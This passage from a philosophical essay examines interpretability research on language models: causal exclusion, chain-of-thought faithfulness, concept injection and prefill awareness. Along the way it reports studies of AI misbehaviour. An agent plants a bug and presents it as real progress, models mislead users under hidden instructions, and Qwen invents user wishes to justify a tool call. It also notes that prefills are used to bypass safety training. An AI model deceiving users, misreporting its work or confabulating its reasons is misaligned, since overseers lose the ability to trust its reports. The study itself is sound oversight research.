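Gurnee and colleagues interpret these results with global workspace theory, a theory of how some information in the brain becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning. According to the theory, many specialised processes run separately and unconsciously, but when information enters a shared workspace, other processes can use it. The researchers think Claude's reportable patterns play a similar role.

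Two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory largely agree. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, call the finding a landmark in consciousness research, partly because nobody designed the model to have a workspace. They also list important differences. Signals in the brain's workspace circulate and sustain themselves, whereas a model passes information through its layers in one direction for each token. Claude has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations. The lens finds about 25 active patterns at a time, compared with three or four items in human working memory, though many are variations on one idea.

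Their commentary is not entirely independent. They discussed drafts with Anthropic's Jack Lindsey and suggested experiments, and Dehaene used Claude Opus 4.8 to help write the first draft. In the collection by Dehaene and colleagues, the philosopher Patrick Butlin and three co-authors also question how the traditional theory, in which the workspace sends information to separate modules, applies to language models. A language model may not have such modules, which would make it unclear what sending information to all of them means.

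One experiment inspired by the neuroscientists is useful whether or not the theory applies. Claude read a passage that hinted at France through croissants and the Louvre, and was told to name either that country or a different one. When the researchers removed "France" from the earlier of the layers where the lens works, Claude could still name it when asked. But Dehaene and Naccache report that Claude became about five times as likely to name France when it was supposed to avoid it. Claude therefore needed the representation of France in those layers to avoid naming the country, but not to name it.

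### Is there anything left for "spider" to do?

A sceptic can accept all these results and still deny that "spider" causes anything. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim developed the best-known argument of this kind, which he discusses in *Mind in a Physical World* (1998). He was writing about minds and brains, but the argument also fits Claude:

1. The exact numbers in the middle of the calculation, together with the weights, are enough to produce the answer 8.
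2. If something already has a complete cause, it doesn't also have a separate one, except in cases like that of a man whom two gunmen shoot dead at the same moment.
3. The representation of "spider" is not identical to the exact numbers, because slightly different numbers could also represent "spider".
4. So the representation of "spider" does not cause the answer.

This is called the exclusion argument because the low-level cause excludes the higher-level one. Keshet makes the related claim that statistical correlations, not reasons, govern a model's behaviour.

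List and Menzies reply that something can be enough to produce an effect without being what makes the difference to it. They borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a pigeon has learned to peck at red things and pecks at a scarlet triangle. The triangle's being scarlet was enough to make the pigeon peck, but it would also have pecked at a crimson triangle, so what made the difference was that the triangle was red. Likewise, if one of the thousands of numbers inside Claude had differed in its sixth decimal place, Claude would presumably still have represented "spider" and still have answered 8. The exact list of numbers therefore did not make the difference to the answer, but the representation of "spider" could have.

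This reply depends on what we mean by a cause. Kim thought a cause was something that produces its effect, and if that is right, the low-level numbers still seem to produce the answer. The swap can't settle the dispute, because Gurnee and colleagues could change "spider" only by changing numbers. The philosopher Michael Baumgartner has argued that this is a general problem for Woodward's account, because we cannot intervene on a higher-level state while holding fixed the lower-level states that it consists of. Woodward answers that we shouldn't try to. Warming a room can melt butter, even though nobody can warm a room without changing how its molecules move.

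A simpler reply may be enough for Claude. The pattern for "spider" is a direction in the same space as the other numbers, so we could identify the representation with the amount of that pattern in the list. The representation would then be one of the low-level causes and would not compete with them. Kim allowed that a mental state could keep its causal power if it reduced to a physical one.

### What triggers an answer and what sets it up

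A pattern can cause an answer even if the pattern's meaning is irrelevant. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), the philosopher Fred Dretske observes that a soprano's high note may shatter a glass, but the meaning of her words has nothing to do with it. Perhaps the pattern for "spider" would likewise produce 8 whatever it stood for.

Dretske's solution is to distinguish triggering causes from structuring causes. Pressing a doorbell triggers the ringing. The electrician's wiring is the structuring cause, because it explains why pressing the button rings a bell instead of opening the garage. Dretske thinks that learning makes meaning a structuring cause of behavior. Suppose a rat learns that a tone means food is available. An internal state that occurs when the tone sounds comes to control the rat's movements because it indicates the tone. What the state indicates therefore helps to explain why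 the rat now runs to the feeder.

A thermostat also contains a metal strip that indicates the temperature by bending as the room cools. But an engineer connected the strip to the heating because she knew what its bending indicated, so for Dretske the reason is hers, not the thermostat's.

A question about webs triggers "spider" in Claude, and "spider" helps to trigger the answer 8. Training is the structuring cause, which means it explains why "spider" leads to 8. Whether the reason is Claude's depends on whether training is more like the rat's learning or the engineer's wiring.

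No engineer connected "spider" to 8. Training adjusted the weights in whatever way improved the model's predictions, and a link between these two patterns presumably helped because the first occurred in text about spiders. So the first pattern's meaning helps explain why the link exists. Developers chose the texts and the measure of success, but someone who trains a rat also chooses the tone and the reward, and we still say that the rat learned.

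A better objection is that training a model is a bit like evolution, which Dretske did not count as learning. A moth dives when it hears a bat because diving helped its ancestors survive, not because of anything the moth itself has learned. Training, too, is normally over before the model starts work, and the company then runs many copies of the result. But evolution replaces one individual with another, whereas training repeatedly corrects the same set of weights in response to their errors, as learning does. The copies have their structure because of those corrections too.

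A more serious difference is that the rat wants the food, whereas a better prediction doesn't satisfy any need of the model's. What "spider" indicates can still explain why it leads to 8, even if the model doesn't want to get anything right. But to explain in Dretske's way why a model pursues an aim of its own, we would also need to identify something it wants.

### Training what the model would say

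In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues changed this structure using a method they call counterfactual reflection training. If a model's unwritten reasoning uses the same patterns as its speech, then changing what it would say about a situation should change how it reasons in that situation, even if nobody asks it to comment.

Researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 begin 10,000 tasks and stopped it partway through each one. They then asked it to reflect, for example on what the most honest course of action would be. Haiku answered with 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution in its context. The constitution sets out the values the company wants Claude to have. The researchers then trained Haiku to give the same answer without the principles. They did not train it on any of the actions in the task. Afterwards, they tested it without asking it to reflect.

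One test used 27 records in which an agent had failed to find a bug in a program, planted one, and then had to report its progress. The average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale where 0 means admitting the fabrication and 1 means presenting it as real. In the other test, Haiku played 100 professional roles with a hidden instruction to mislead the user, such as by exaggerating a legal risk to earn higher fees. Its average deception score fell from 0.38 to 0.05.

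The lens now showed more words such as "ethical" and "honestly" before Haiku answered. The researchers removed these patterns to test whether they affected the answers. In the test about planted bugs, the trained model's score, where higher means less honest, rose from 0.07 to 0.22, almost to where it had started. The untrained model stayed at 0.25, so removing the patterns does not make every model less honest. In the test with professional roles, the trained model's score rose from 0.05 to 0.23, but the untrained model's also rose, from 0.38 to 0.48, so part of the effect there may be unrelated to the new training.

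Nanda likes the method but does not think the result is much evidence about whether models have a workspace, because other theories could have predicted it too. The result still bears on Dretske's question. The training rewarded Haiku for talking about honesty and never for giving an honest report, yet its reports became more honest. Earlier training must therefore have already linked the patterns for honesty to honest behaviour to some extent. Anthropic supplied the principles and decided when Haiku should think of them, but the new training did not have to teach Haiku what honesty required in each case.

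## Written reasoning that does or does not produce the answer

Claude never wrote the word "spider", yet the concept helped to produce its answer. A model can also write out a step and then reach its answer without using it. Many current models write a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning before the answer. People who use or supervise these models often read it to find out why a model answered as it did. That works only if the reasons in the text are the ones that led to the answer.

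### Having a reason and acting on it

Suppose a man visits his rich aunt every Sunday. He is fond of her, and he also hopes to inherit her house. Both are reasons to visit, but perhaps he goes only because of the house. In 1963 Donald Davidson argued that the reason for which someone acts must be a cause of the act. The lecture notes *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* quote his argument that someone can have a reason and perform the act, "and yet this reason not be the reason why he did it". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, he thought only causation could explain the difference.

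Davidson's view became the dominant one, as *Reasons, actions, and the will* reports, but it has critics. *Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength* argues that he also needs the idea that some reasons move us more strongly than others, and that people who deny that reasons are causes can use the same idea. On either view, it would help to know whether the man would keep visiting if his aunt left the house to a charity. If he stops, the house mattered, but if he keeps going we learn less, because his fondness might then be enough to bring him even if the house was his reason before.

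Davidson's condition is necessary but not sufficient, because one thought can cause another without reasoning, as when the number 42 reminds someone of a bus route. In *What Is Inference?* (2014), the philosopher Paul Boghossian therefore requires that a reasoner take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion because of that. Philosophers call this the taking condition.

The condition threatens to start a regress that Lewis Carroll described in 1895, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*. Carroll used an example from geometry, but a shopping bill works as well:

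- A: The tickets cost 42 pounds.
- B: There is a discount of 5 pounds.
- Z: The bill is 37 pounds.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z. Achilles asks him to accept a further premise, C, that if A and B are true, Z is true. The Tortoise agrees, and Achilles writes C down. But the Tortoise still doesn't accept Z, and now wants another premise, that if A, B and C are true, Z is true. However many premises Achilles adds, the Tortoise never has to draw the conclusion.

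If taking A and B to support Z means believing a further claim, C, the reasoner still has to get to Z, now from three premises. So taking must be something other than holding one more belief. Boghossian suggests that the reasoner follows a rule, though he finds it hard to explain what following a rule is. A simpler suggestion is that she is disposed to change her conclusion when the premises change. We can test a language model for this disposition, but it can only be part of taking, since a pocket calculator would also give a different result if we typed in a different price.

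Carroll's story also suggests that a model's reasoning won't improve merely because the model writes that each step supports the next. Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested something close to this in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*. They had DeepSeek-V3.2 judge whether 100 film reviews were positive. Removing a single sentence of its reasoning changed the answer 14.1 per cent of the time. When they told the model to explain why each step was necessary, it wrote about 18 steps per review instead of 12, but removing one changed the answer only 15.4 per cent of the time.

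### The price of three tickets

It is easy to test whether a model uses its written reasoning on a small sum. A model is asked for the price of three tickets at 14 pounds each with 5 pounds off, and writes "3 tickets at 14 cost 42, minus 5 is 37". An experimenter changes 42 to 45, deletes everything after it, and lets the model continue. If the model answers 40, it used the written step, because 45 − 5 = 40. If it answers 37, it did not use the altered step, and must have either worked out 42 again from the question or already had the answer. An answer of 38 would show only that the change had disturbed it.

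The model might also write that 3 × 14 is really 42, and then answer 37. In that case it has read the incorrect step and rejected it. A model that answers 40 has used the step without correcting it. The test shows whether a written step produces the answer, but a model can use a step that it should have questioned.

Researchers began running tests of this kind in 2023. Lanham, Chen and colleagues cut models' written reasoning short or put mistakes into it, and found that how much the answer depended on the reasoning varied by model and task. That year, Turpin, Michael and colleagues also showed that an irrelevant feature of the prompt could sway a model's answer without appearing in its explanation.

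When researchers edit the text of a model's reasoning, the model can see that the edited step clashes with the question. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, avoided this by changing the model's internal states and leaving the words alone. They gave two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-1.7B, a list of facts about things with invented names, and questions that took two to six look-ups to answer. For each step of the written reasoning, they prepared a second prompt with one fact changed, so that the step produced a different name. They recorded the model's internal states as it wrote that name, and copied them into the original run at the same step. They counted the step as used only if the model then gave the exact answer that the other name led to.

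Qwen3-4B did so in 76.9 per cent of cases, compared with 11.3 per cent when the researchers copied the numbers into a random place. Editing the text of the same steps raised the figure to 88.2 per cent. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that editing overstates how much models depend on their reasoning. They may be right, but their own method could miss some dependence. They replaced the numbers at one layer, so the original name was still present in earlier layers and could affect later words. Even when they changed the underlying fact inside the model in this way, it gave the predicted answer only 83 per cent of the time.

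The result for Qwen3-1.7B fell from 68.4 per cent with two look-ups to 29.7 per cent with six. Its written steps may matter less in long problems, but a weak model also has more chances there to make a mistake between the altered step and the predicted answer. Its results after text editing must have fallen as well, since they stayed only 9 to 19 points higher than these throughout.

### Easy sums and hard ones

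Jia and Mu (2026) suspected that models use their written steps more when a task is difficult for them. For *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, they took problems that Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, had answered correctly, put an error in one step, deleted the steps after it, and had Gemma continue. On school maths problems, where Gemma was usually right, it followed the error to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time. It did so 22.3 per cent of the time on exam questions from many subjects, and 40.9 per cent of the time on a set of harder reasoning puzzles.

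The kinds of error differed between these tasks, so Jia and Mu also planted wrong numbers in harder arithmetic. Gemma followed them 64.5 per cent of the time. The automatic scoring seems to have exaggerated some of the differences. When two people checked a random sample, they found rates of 0, 15 and 24 per cent for the three original sets, in the same order as the automatic scores but over a smaller range.

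Training also makes a difference. A small model derived from DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason at length, followed only 16.8 per cent of the planted errors in the hardest set, while Meta's Llama-3.1-8B followed 65.5 per cent. Ignoring or correcting a planted error leads to better answers, so a low figure does not mean that the model reasons badly.

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured a model's confidence instead of waiting for a different answer. Let m be the amount by which the score of the right answer exceeds that of the best wrong one. They corrupted a step, deleted the later steps, and calculated

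loss = 100 × (m(clean) − m(corrupted)) / |m(clean)|

If the margin falls from 4 to 1, the loss is 75 per cent. On school maths problems, the average loss was 96.7 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B and 61.5 per cent for Gemma-2-9B.

Jia and Mu's apparently contradictory finding, that the same Gemma model almost never followed errors in problems from the same collection, came from a different test. They let Gemma carry on writing after the error, so it could work out the right figure again before it answered. Ye and colleagues measured the answer straight after the corrupted step, which left Gemma no chance to correct the error.

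On logic puzzles about invented creatures, Gemma's loss was minus 52.5 per cent, meaning it became more confident in the right answer when one step of its reasoning was wrong and the rest was missing. It solved 99 per cent of these puzzles when its reasoning was intact, but apparently did not depend on following the written steps.

Ye and colleagues also claim that the influence of the steps peaks about 70 to 85 per cent of the way through the reasoning and then fades. The evidence is mixed. On the logic puzzles, the last of 16 steps had the most influence for two of the three models, so no decline followed the peak. Their method also deletes everything after the corrupted step. As they acknowledge, a late corruption may do little damage because the earlier steps had already given the model enough to reach the answer.

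### Somebody else's argument

These experiments all change a single step, whereas *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) inserted a whole argument at the start of a model's reasoning. Another model wrote a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer to each of 7,186 problems in areas such as maths, code and law. *RFEval* then tested 12 open-weight models, keeping only cases where the inserted argument disagreed with the model's usual view.

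A model passed only if its reasoning and answer agreed, both with and without the insertion, unless it explained why its conclusion had changed. The insertion also had to change the conclusion of either the reasoning or the answer. Almost half of the outputs (49.7 per cent) failed, mostly because the model changed its conclusion without explaining why. In the ticket problem, a model would fail this way if the inserted argument concluded that the bill was 40 and the model answered 37 without explaining the difference.

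Under the second condition, a model that pointed out the flaw, explained it and kept its original answer would also fail, because its answer would not have changed. The 49.7 per cent figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often models give false accounts of their reasoning, although it includes many cases in which a reader could not follow how the model got from its argument to its answer.

Comparing versions of the same model is more useful. Adding reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, but not explanations of how the model recovered from wrong ones, lowered the pass rate from 60.1 to 46.3 per cent for MiMo-7B and from 61.4 to 50.9 per cent for Olmo-3-7B.

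### Settled before the first word?

A model might choose its answer before it writes anything. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, looked for such choices in Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B when the models had to either call a software tool or reply without one. They trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier, to predict the choice from the model's internal numbers just before the reasoning began. In every test, when given one case in which the model would call a tool and one in which it wouldn't, the probe rated the first as more likely to lead to a tool call more than 90 per cent of the time.

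They then pushed the internal numbers toward or away from a tool call. At full strength, this reversed the model's action in 11 to 79 per cent of cases, depending on the model, the direction and the test. Pushing in a direction taken from an unrelated task reversed none. In one example, a user asked Qwen to play the song "Baby Shark" when the only tool was a volume control. Normally Qwen replied that it couldn't play music. When pushed toward a tool call, it reasoned that the user must have meant the volume control, and set the volume to 100.

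In one test, pushing Qwen toward a tool call changed its action in 62 of 100 cases. Two AI judges agreed about 58 of those 62, and in 53 of the 58 they found that Qwen had made up facts, settings or user wishes to justify the call.

These results show that something other than the stated reasons can influence a model without appearing in its text. They are weaker evidence that the reasoning came too late to matter. The same push toward a tool call changed Qwen's action in 62 per cent of cases when it reasoned first, but in only 29 per cent when it answered without reasoning. If the choice had already been final, writing out reasons should have made no difference. The push also continued while the model wrote, so it affected more than the model's state before the first word. And a probe may succeed because the question makes the choice predictable, just as we can guess that a child will answer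 4 to "What is 2 + 2?" before she has thought about it.

A probe may also read the next word the model will write instead of the answer it has chosen. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this on puzzles where a model considers several candidates. Just before Qwen3.5-4B first named a wrong candidate, their probe identified that candidate 96.6 per cent of the time. From the same internal numbers, a second probe identified the final answer 22.1 per cent of the time, close to the 18.6 per cent expected by chance. In a different model and task, however, they could read the final answer more strongly than the next candidate. The problem is also less serious for Esakkiraja and colleagues, whose models usually wrote hundreds of tokens before acting.

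### Disclosure, use and sufficiency

Researchers usually call a chain of thought faithful if it matches how the model reached its answer, but they measure several different things under that name. Suppose the ticket question comes with a note that a teacher thinks the answer is 37. The note may sway the model without appearing in its reasoning, which is the kind of failure of disclosure that Turpin and colleagues found. The same model may still use the 42 it wrote down, which an experimenter could test by changing it to 45 and seeing whether the answer changes. The line "42 minus 5 is 37" may also be sufficient for the answer, meaning the model would give the same answer if it saw only that line.

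Basu and Chakraborty measured whether each sentence of a model's written reasoning was needed for its answer, and whether it was sufficient alone. For GPT-5.4 judging film reviews, removing a sentence changed the answer 0.1 per cent of the time, and one sentence alone was enough 98.2 per cent of the time. They call such reasoning decorative. But a critic who calls a film dull, badly acted and too long may mean all three complaints, even though any one of them would justify her verdict. Removing one reason at a time can't distinguish her from a critic who made up all three after reaching a verdict.

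Their results for another model, Kimi-K2.5, show that a model can depend on its written reasoning as a whole but rarely on any single sentence. It solved 2 per cent of maths problems when it had to answer immediately and 96 per cent when it could write out its reasoning, yet removing one sentence changed the answer only 1.4 per cent of the time.

Removing a sentence from the written reasoning of OpenAI's o4-mini changed its answer 88.3 per cent of the time on film reviews. That is surprisingly high, because few reviews depend on a single remark, and it may partly reflect how the model handles text with a gap in it. Basu and Chakraborty attribute such results to reinforcement learning, but in RFEval that training made models less faithful. Both could be true, since a model may depend heavily on each sentence and still switch views without explanation. RFEval is better evidence of what the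 training does, because it compared versions of the same model, while Basu and Chakraborty compared models from different companies that differ in many other ways.

### Reasoning that stays off the page

A model that ignores its written steps may still have reasoned. A child who can do the ticket sum in her head may write down the working only because her teacher requires it. If someone changes her written 42 to 45, she still answers 37. The working did not produce her answer, but it accurately records how she got it. Models can also take steps that they don't write, as Claude did with the spider, and Jia and Mu accept that their test cannot rule this out.

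Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, compared what happened inside five models when they answered directly and when they wrote out their reasoning first. Many of the same internal concepts were active both times. Removing these shared concepts made the answer much less probable, while removing the same number of other active concepts had almost no effect. Some of the important concepts did not appear in the written reasoning.

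Davidson's condition applies to the reason, not the sentence that expresses it. If an unwritten step from 42 to 37 causes the answer, the model meets the condition even though the written step has no effect. The experiments on text can therefore show that a model used a written step, but a negative result doesn't settle whether an internal step caused the answer.

### Four pairs of stockings

People also give reasons that did not cause their choices. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a display where passers-by chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but people picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the researchers asked whether it had mattered, nearly everyone said no. Nisbett and Wilson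 argued that people in such situations do not observe what caused their choice and instead offer a cause that would usually be plausible. Psychologists call this confabulation when the speaker believes the explanation.

Qwen's account of the volume control is similar, since Qwen gave a plausible story that left out something that had influenced it. It may have learned such stories from human explanations in its training texts. The comparison supports a similarity in behaviour, but not necessarily in what produces that behaviour, because whether a model sincerely believes anything it writes is a separate question.

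A chain of thought also differs in timing, because it comes before the answer and becomes part of the input from which the model produces it. The people at the display explained a choice they had already made, so the explanation couldn't have affected it. They are more like a model that explains its secret number only when a user asks. A chain of thought is more like thinking aloud while solving a problem. The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that such reports are more reliable than later explanations, because the speaker puts into words what she is attending to at the time. But most people could have solved an easy problem silently, whereas Kimi-K2.5 could hardly do maths at all without writing.

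Nisbett and Wilson's findings are compatible with people sometimes acting for the reasons they give. If a woman finds her change is 5 pounds short and complains about it, the missing money is usually her reason. Similarly, the fact that Qwen invented reasons in one experiment doesn't show that written reasoning is always invented.

### Reading over a model's shoulder

A suspicious chain of thought gives an overseer good reason to investigate, but an innocent-looking one is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. The chain of thought is most informative on tasks the model finds hard, because the written reasoning is more likely to produce the answer there. But those are also the tasks on which a model tends to follow a false step that someone else has supplied, for example in a web page or a tool's output. Jia and Mu point out that the overseer then has to catch the error before the model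 acts on it.

An overseer who can edit a model's reasoning could run the ticket test on a sample of real tasks, changing a step to see whether the action changes. The result would hold only for that kind of task, given how differently Gemma treated wrong numbers in easy and hard arithmetic. The overseer would also need to repeat the test after further training. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model had become harder to monitor. An overseer therefore also needs a record that does not depend on the model's own account of what the system did, such as a log of the files it changed and the messages it sent.

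## A word the model did not choose: whether models recognise and direct their own states

To endorse its output, a model must at least recognise that output as its own. Researchers can test this with a prefill, which is text that someone inserts into a model's reply as if the model had written it. The model receives the inserted words in the same form as its own earlier words, with no label to tell them apart.

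In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) showed Anthropic's Claude models a sentence such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall" and asked what word it made them think of. He inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's reply, then asked whether the model had meant to say it or whether it was an accident. The models typically called it an accident.

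### Bread on the shopping list

Lindsey then repeated the conversation with one change inside the model. To find a pattern of numbers for bread, he recorded the model's internal state just before it answered the request "Tell me about bread", and subtracted its average state for 100 other words. He calls adding such a pattern to a model's internal state concept injection. If h is the list of numbers at one layer and v(bread) is the pattern, the new list is

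h + α · v(bread)

where α sets the strength. He made this change only while the model was reading the sentence about the painting, before "bread" appeared in its reply. Claude Opus 4.1 then tended to say that it had meant the word, and it made up an explanation of why bread had come to mind. In one case the explanation was so odd that the model backed away from it.

He tried this with 50 random pairs of a sentence and an inserted word, and counted how often the model called the word an accident. For comparison, he ran the same conversations with no injection and with the pattern for another random word. If disturbing the model in any way made it more agreeable, the wrong word should have worked as well as the right one. He also tried injecting the right word too late, while the model was reading the question about whether it had meant its reply, which did not have a similar effect.

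Injecting the matching word beforehand significantly reduced the apologies, but only at layers around the middle of the model. Lindsey graphs the reduction but does not give a number. The reduction was largest in Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, the most capable models he tested, and smaller in many others. He used the best combination of layer and injection strength for each model, so some of the small reductions may be due to chance. He also counted a model as accepting the word if it claimed to have meant it and then backed down.

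The text was identical with and without the injection, so a model that only reread the conversation would have given the same answer both times. The answer changed, so it depends partly on a state from before the reply. Shkolnikov's models had no such state when they reported a secret number, because they had never chosen one.

The model seems to check whether a word matches its earlier state, but the check does not reveal who produced that state. Similarly, suppose a woman finds a loaf that a stranger has put in her basket. If there is no bread on her shopping list, she says there has been a mistake. If the stranger has also written "bread" on the list, she may say that she meant to buy it, and suppose that it was for tomorrow's breakfast.

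It is also unclear how much the earlier state resembles an intention. The injection may have made the sentence seem related to bread, so that "bread" looked like a reasonable reply. Lindsey measured whether the model could still copy the sentence, to check that he had not simply overwritten it, but the model could pass that test even if the sentence seemed related to bread. He accepts that the model may draw on anything between the raw text and a finished plan. The simplest mechanism he suggests is a component that compares the word in the reply with the words that earlier states had made likely. This would help a model predict text and spot prefills, which people often use to get round safety training.

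### Noticing an injected thought

Lindsey also told models that he could inject "thoughts" and would do so in half of the trials, then asked whether they detected one and what it was about. An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent and the model reported a thought before naming it correctly. The order mattered because the injection could otherwise make a model start writing about oceans, and the model could then infer the injected thought from its own words.

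Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time at the best layer and strength. Anthropic's publicly released models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, which would be unlikely if the true rate were above about 3 per cent. Injections also did not make Opus 4.1 say yes to unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. In one of the many failures, a model injected with "ocean" denied detecting anything and added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed".

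Lindsey counts a model's report on its own state as introspective only if the report is accurate and depends on that state, and the model has not just inferred the state from its own output. The model must also internally represent that it is in that state. For example, recognising that it has "a thought about love" requires more than an urge to write "love". Lindsey admits that he has only indirect evidence that models meet this last condition.

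Noticing a thought and knowing what it is about may be separate abilities. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in 4 to 54 per cent of its coherent answers, but identified the right concept in only 1 to 14 per cent. Neither model reported an injection when there was none, though there were only 30 such trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it was "apple" 74.8 per cent of the time. If Qwen had partly recognised the injected concept, its wrong guesses should have been related to it.

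Qwen's wrong guesses came after about 12 words, and its right ones after 15 to 43, depending on the layer. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before Qwen began its answer, it still reported an injection about as often, but at later layers it mentioned the right concept much less. They conclude that the models detect something unusual without identifying it, and then guess. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people who make up reasons for their choices.

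The evidence that models notice injections is also weaker than it looks. At many layers, Qwen was just as likely to report an injection into another model as into itself. At one of the better settings, it said 29 per cent of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3 per cent of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injections into itself more often than it made either claim, so a real effect remains at that setting. At other layers, much of the apparent success may be a tendency to say yes to strange questions.

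In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues had more success getting Claude to identify the content of an injected thought. They prefilled its reply with a claim to have detected one, so that Claude only had to name it. With nothing injected, its most likely answer was "elephant". When they injected a concept such as lightning while Claude was reading the user's message, it named that concept in most trials and did not say the word earlier in the reply. But the prefill forced Claude to name something, so the injection could have produced the same answer by making "lightning" the most likely word at that point, even if Claude had noticed nothing about its own state.

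*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looks for the mechanism, mainly in Google's Gemma 3 27B. Lindsey helped supervise this work, so it is not independent of his. Some components soon after the injection layer respond to many kinds of unusual patterns and suppress later components that would otherwise make the model answer no. Naming the concept depends largely on different components in later layers, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's results.

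The ability also depends on training. Before its training as an assistant, Gemma reported an injection about 40 per cent of the time whether or not there was one. In another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, the ability first appeared when developers trained the model on pairs of better and worse replies. Training can also hide the ability. When Macar and colleagues removed the internal pattern behind Gemma's refusals, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent. They suspect that developers teach models to deny having thoughts, which would make a model's denial weak evidence that it has nothing to report.

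### Whose words are these?

Safety researchers often write the start of a model's response themselves, which is called a prefill, to see how the model would carry on after misbehaving. The results may mislead them if the model can tell that it did not write the prefill. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, four of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested how often models can tell.

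They used 1,527 harmless questions, such as whether the model would choose indie games or blockbuster games, and kept only those on which a model gave the same answer to seven wordings. They then inserted text in favour of the other option as part of the model's reasoning, as the opening of its answer, or as a complete earlier reply. Afterwards they asked the model whether anyone had inserted any of its text.

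Claude Opus 4.5 recognised between 9 and 35 per cent of these insertions, depending on where they appeared, and never disowned text that nobody had altered. At the 35 per cent rate, its average accuracy across altered and unaltered text was (35 + 100) / 2, or about 68 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In the most favourable version of the test, it recognised 95 per cent of insertions into its reasoning. Warning models about possible insertions also increased false alarms.

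Style was one of the main clues models used to judge whether text was their own. Anthropic's models flagged inserted reasoning much more often when a different model had rephrased it, and insertions that imitated a model's own replies were harder for it to spot. In records of programming work, Opus 4.5 mentioned hidden formatting tags that the testing software had accidentally added to another model's messages. Some models, including GPT-5.2, were readier to claim work as their own when it had succeeded. Opus 4.6 disowned almost everything in these records, including most of its own successes.

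Anyone who reads the text can use clues like these. A teacher, for example, can notice that an essay doesn't sound like her pupil without access to the pupil's thoughts. Lindsey's injections point to a way of recognising words that an outside reader can't use. But Wang and colleagues did not examine the models' internal states, so we don't know how much this other way contributed to their results.

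### Thinking about lemons on request

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether models can direct their own internal states by telling Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a crooked painting. They examined those states with the Jacobian lens, their tool for translating internal states into words. Partway through the word "crookedly", the top word in several layers was "orange". When they told Claude to work out 3² − 2 while copying instead, the lens showed "nine" and then "seven".

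They repeated this with many topics and sums, and counted how often the target became the top word in the lens at any layer and any point in the copying. This almost never happened without an instruction, but it happened in a substantial share of trials when they told models to think about the target, and larger models tended to do better. When they told models to ignore the target, it appeared much less often, but still more than with no instruction. People have the same difficulty when a psychologist tells them not to think about a white bear.

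Lindsey measured this kind of control differently. He told models to write a sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated word such as "aquariums". For each token of the sentence, he then calculated the cosine similarity between the model's internal state h and the pattern v for that word:

cos(h, v) = (h · v) / (|h| |v|)

The result is 1 if h and v point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. On average, every model represented the word more strongly when he told it to think about the word than when he told it not to. Most models represented the word more strongly than unrelated words even when he told them not to think about it. Promising a reward for thinking about the word had a similar effect to an instruction. In Opus 4.1, the representation faded by the last layer, so the model could represent the word internally with practically no effect on what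 it wrote.

Some of this effect comes from mentioning the topic at all. Even an instruction to ignore aquariums contains the word "aquariums", and Gurnee and colleagues found that mentioning a topic can activate it almost as strongly as an instruction to focus on it. The gap between "think" and "don't think" is better evidence of control, since both instructions contain the word. Lindsey found that this gap shrank or disappeared when the user merely remarked that he often thought, or didn't often think, about aquariums. The models were therefore responding to the instruction, not just to a positive or negative phrase.

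But following an instruction is a limited form of self-direction. Lindsey suspects that the instruction marks the word as worth attending to, through a mechanism that developed so models could talk about a topic on request. A person can also stop dwelling on an insult because she decides it isn't worth her time. These experiments did not test whether a model would suppress a state because of its own assessment of it.

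Claude shows some signs of monitoring its own states. Gurnee and colleagues report that "damn" appeared in the lens when Claude failed to suppress a thought, and "BUT" when a prefill went against its preferences. Both words were weak or absent before Claude was trained as an assistant. They suggest that Claude registers a mismatch, but the experiment with the Spanish passage showed that a word can appear in the lens without influencing what the model does.

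### The shopper and the detective

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argued that people know what they are intentionally doing without having to observe it. A woman who writes on a blackboard with her eyes shut can say what she is writing, though she must look to see whether it is legible.

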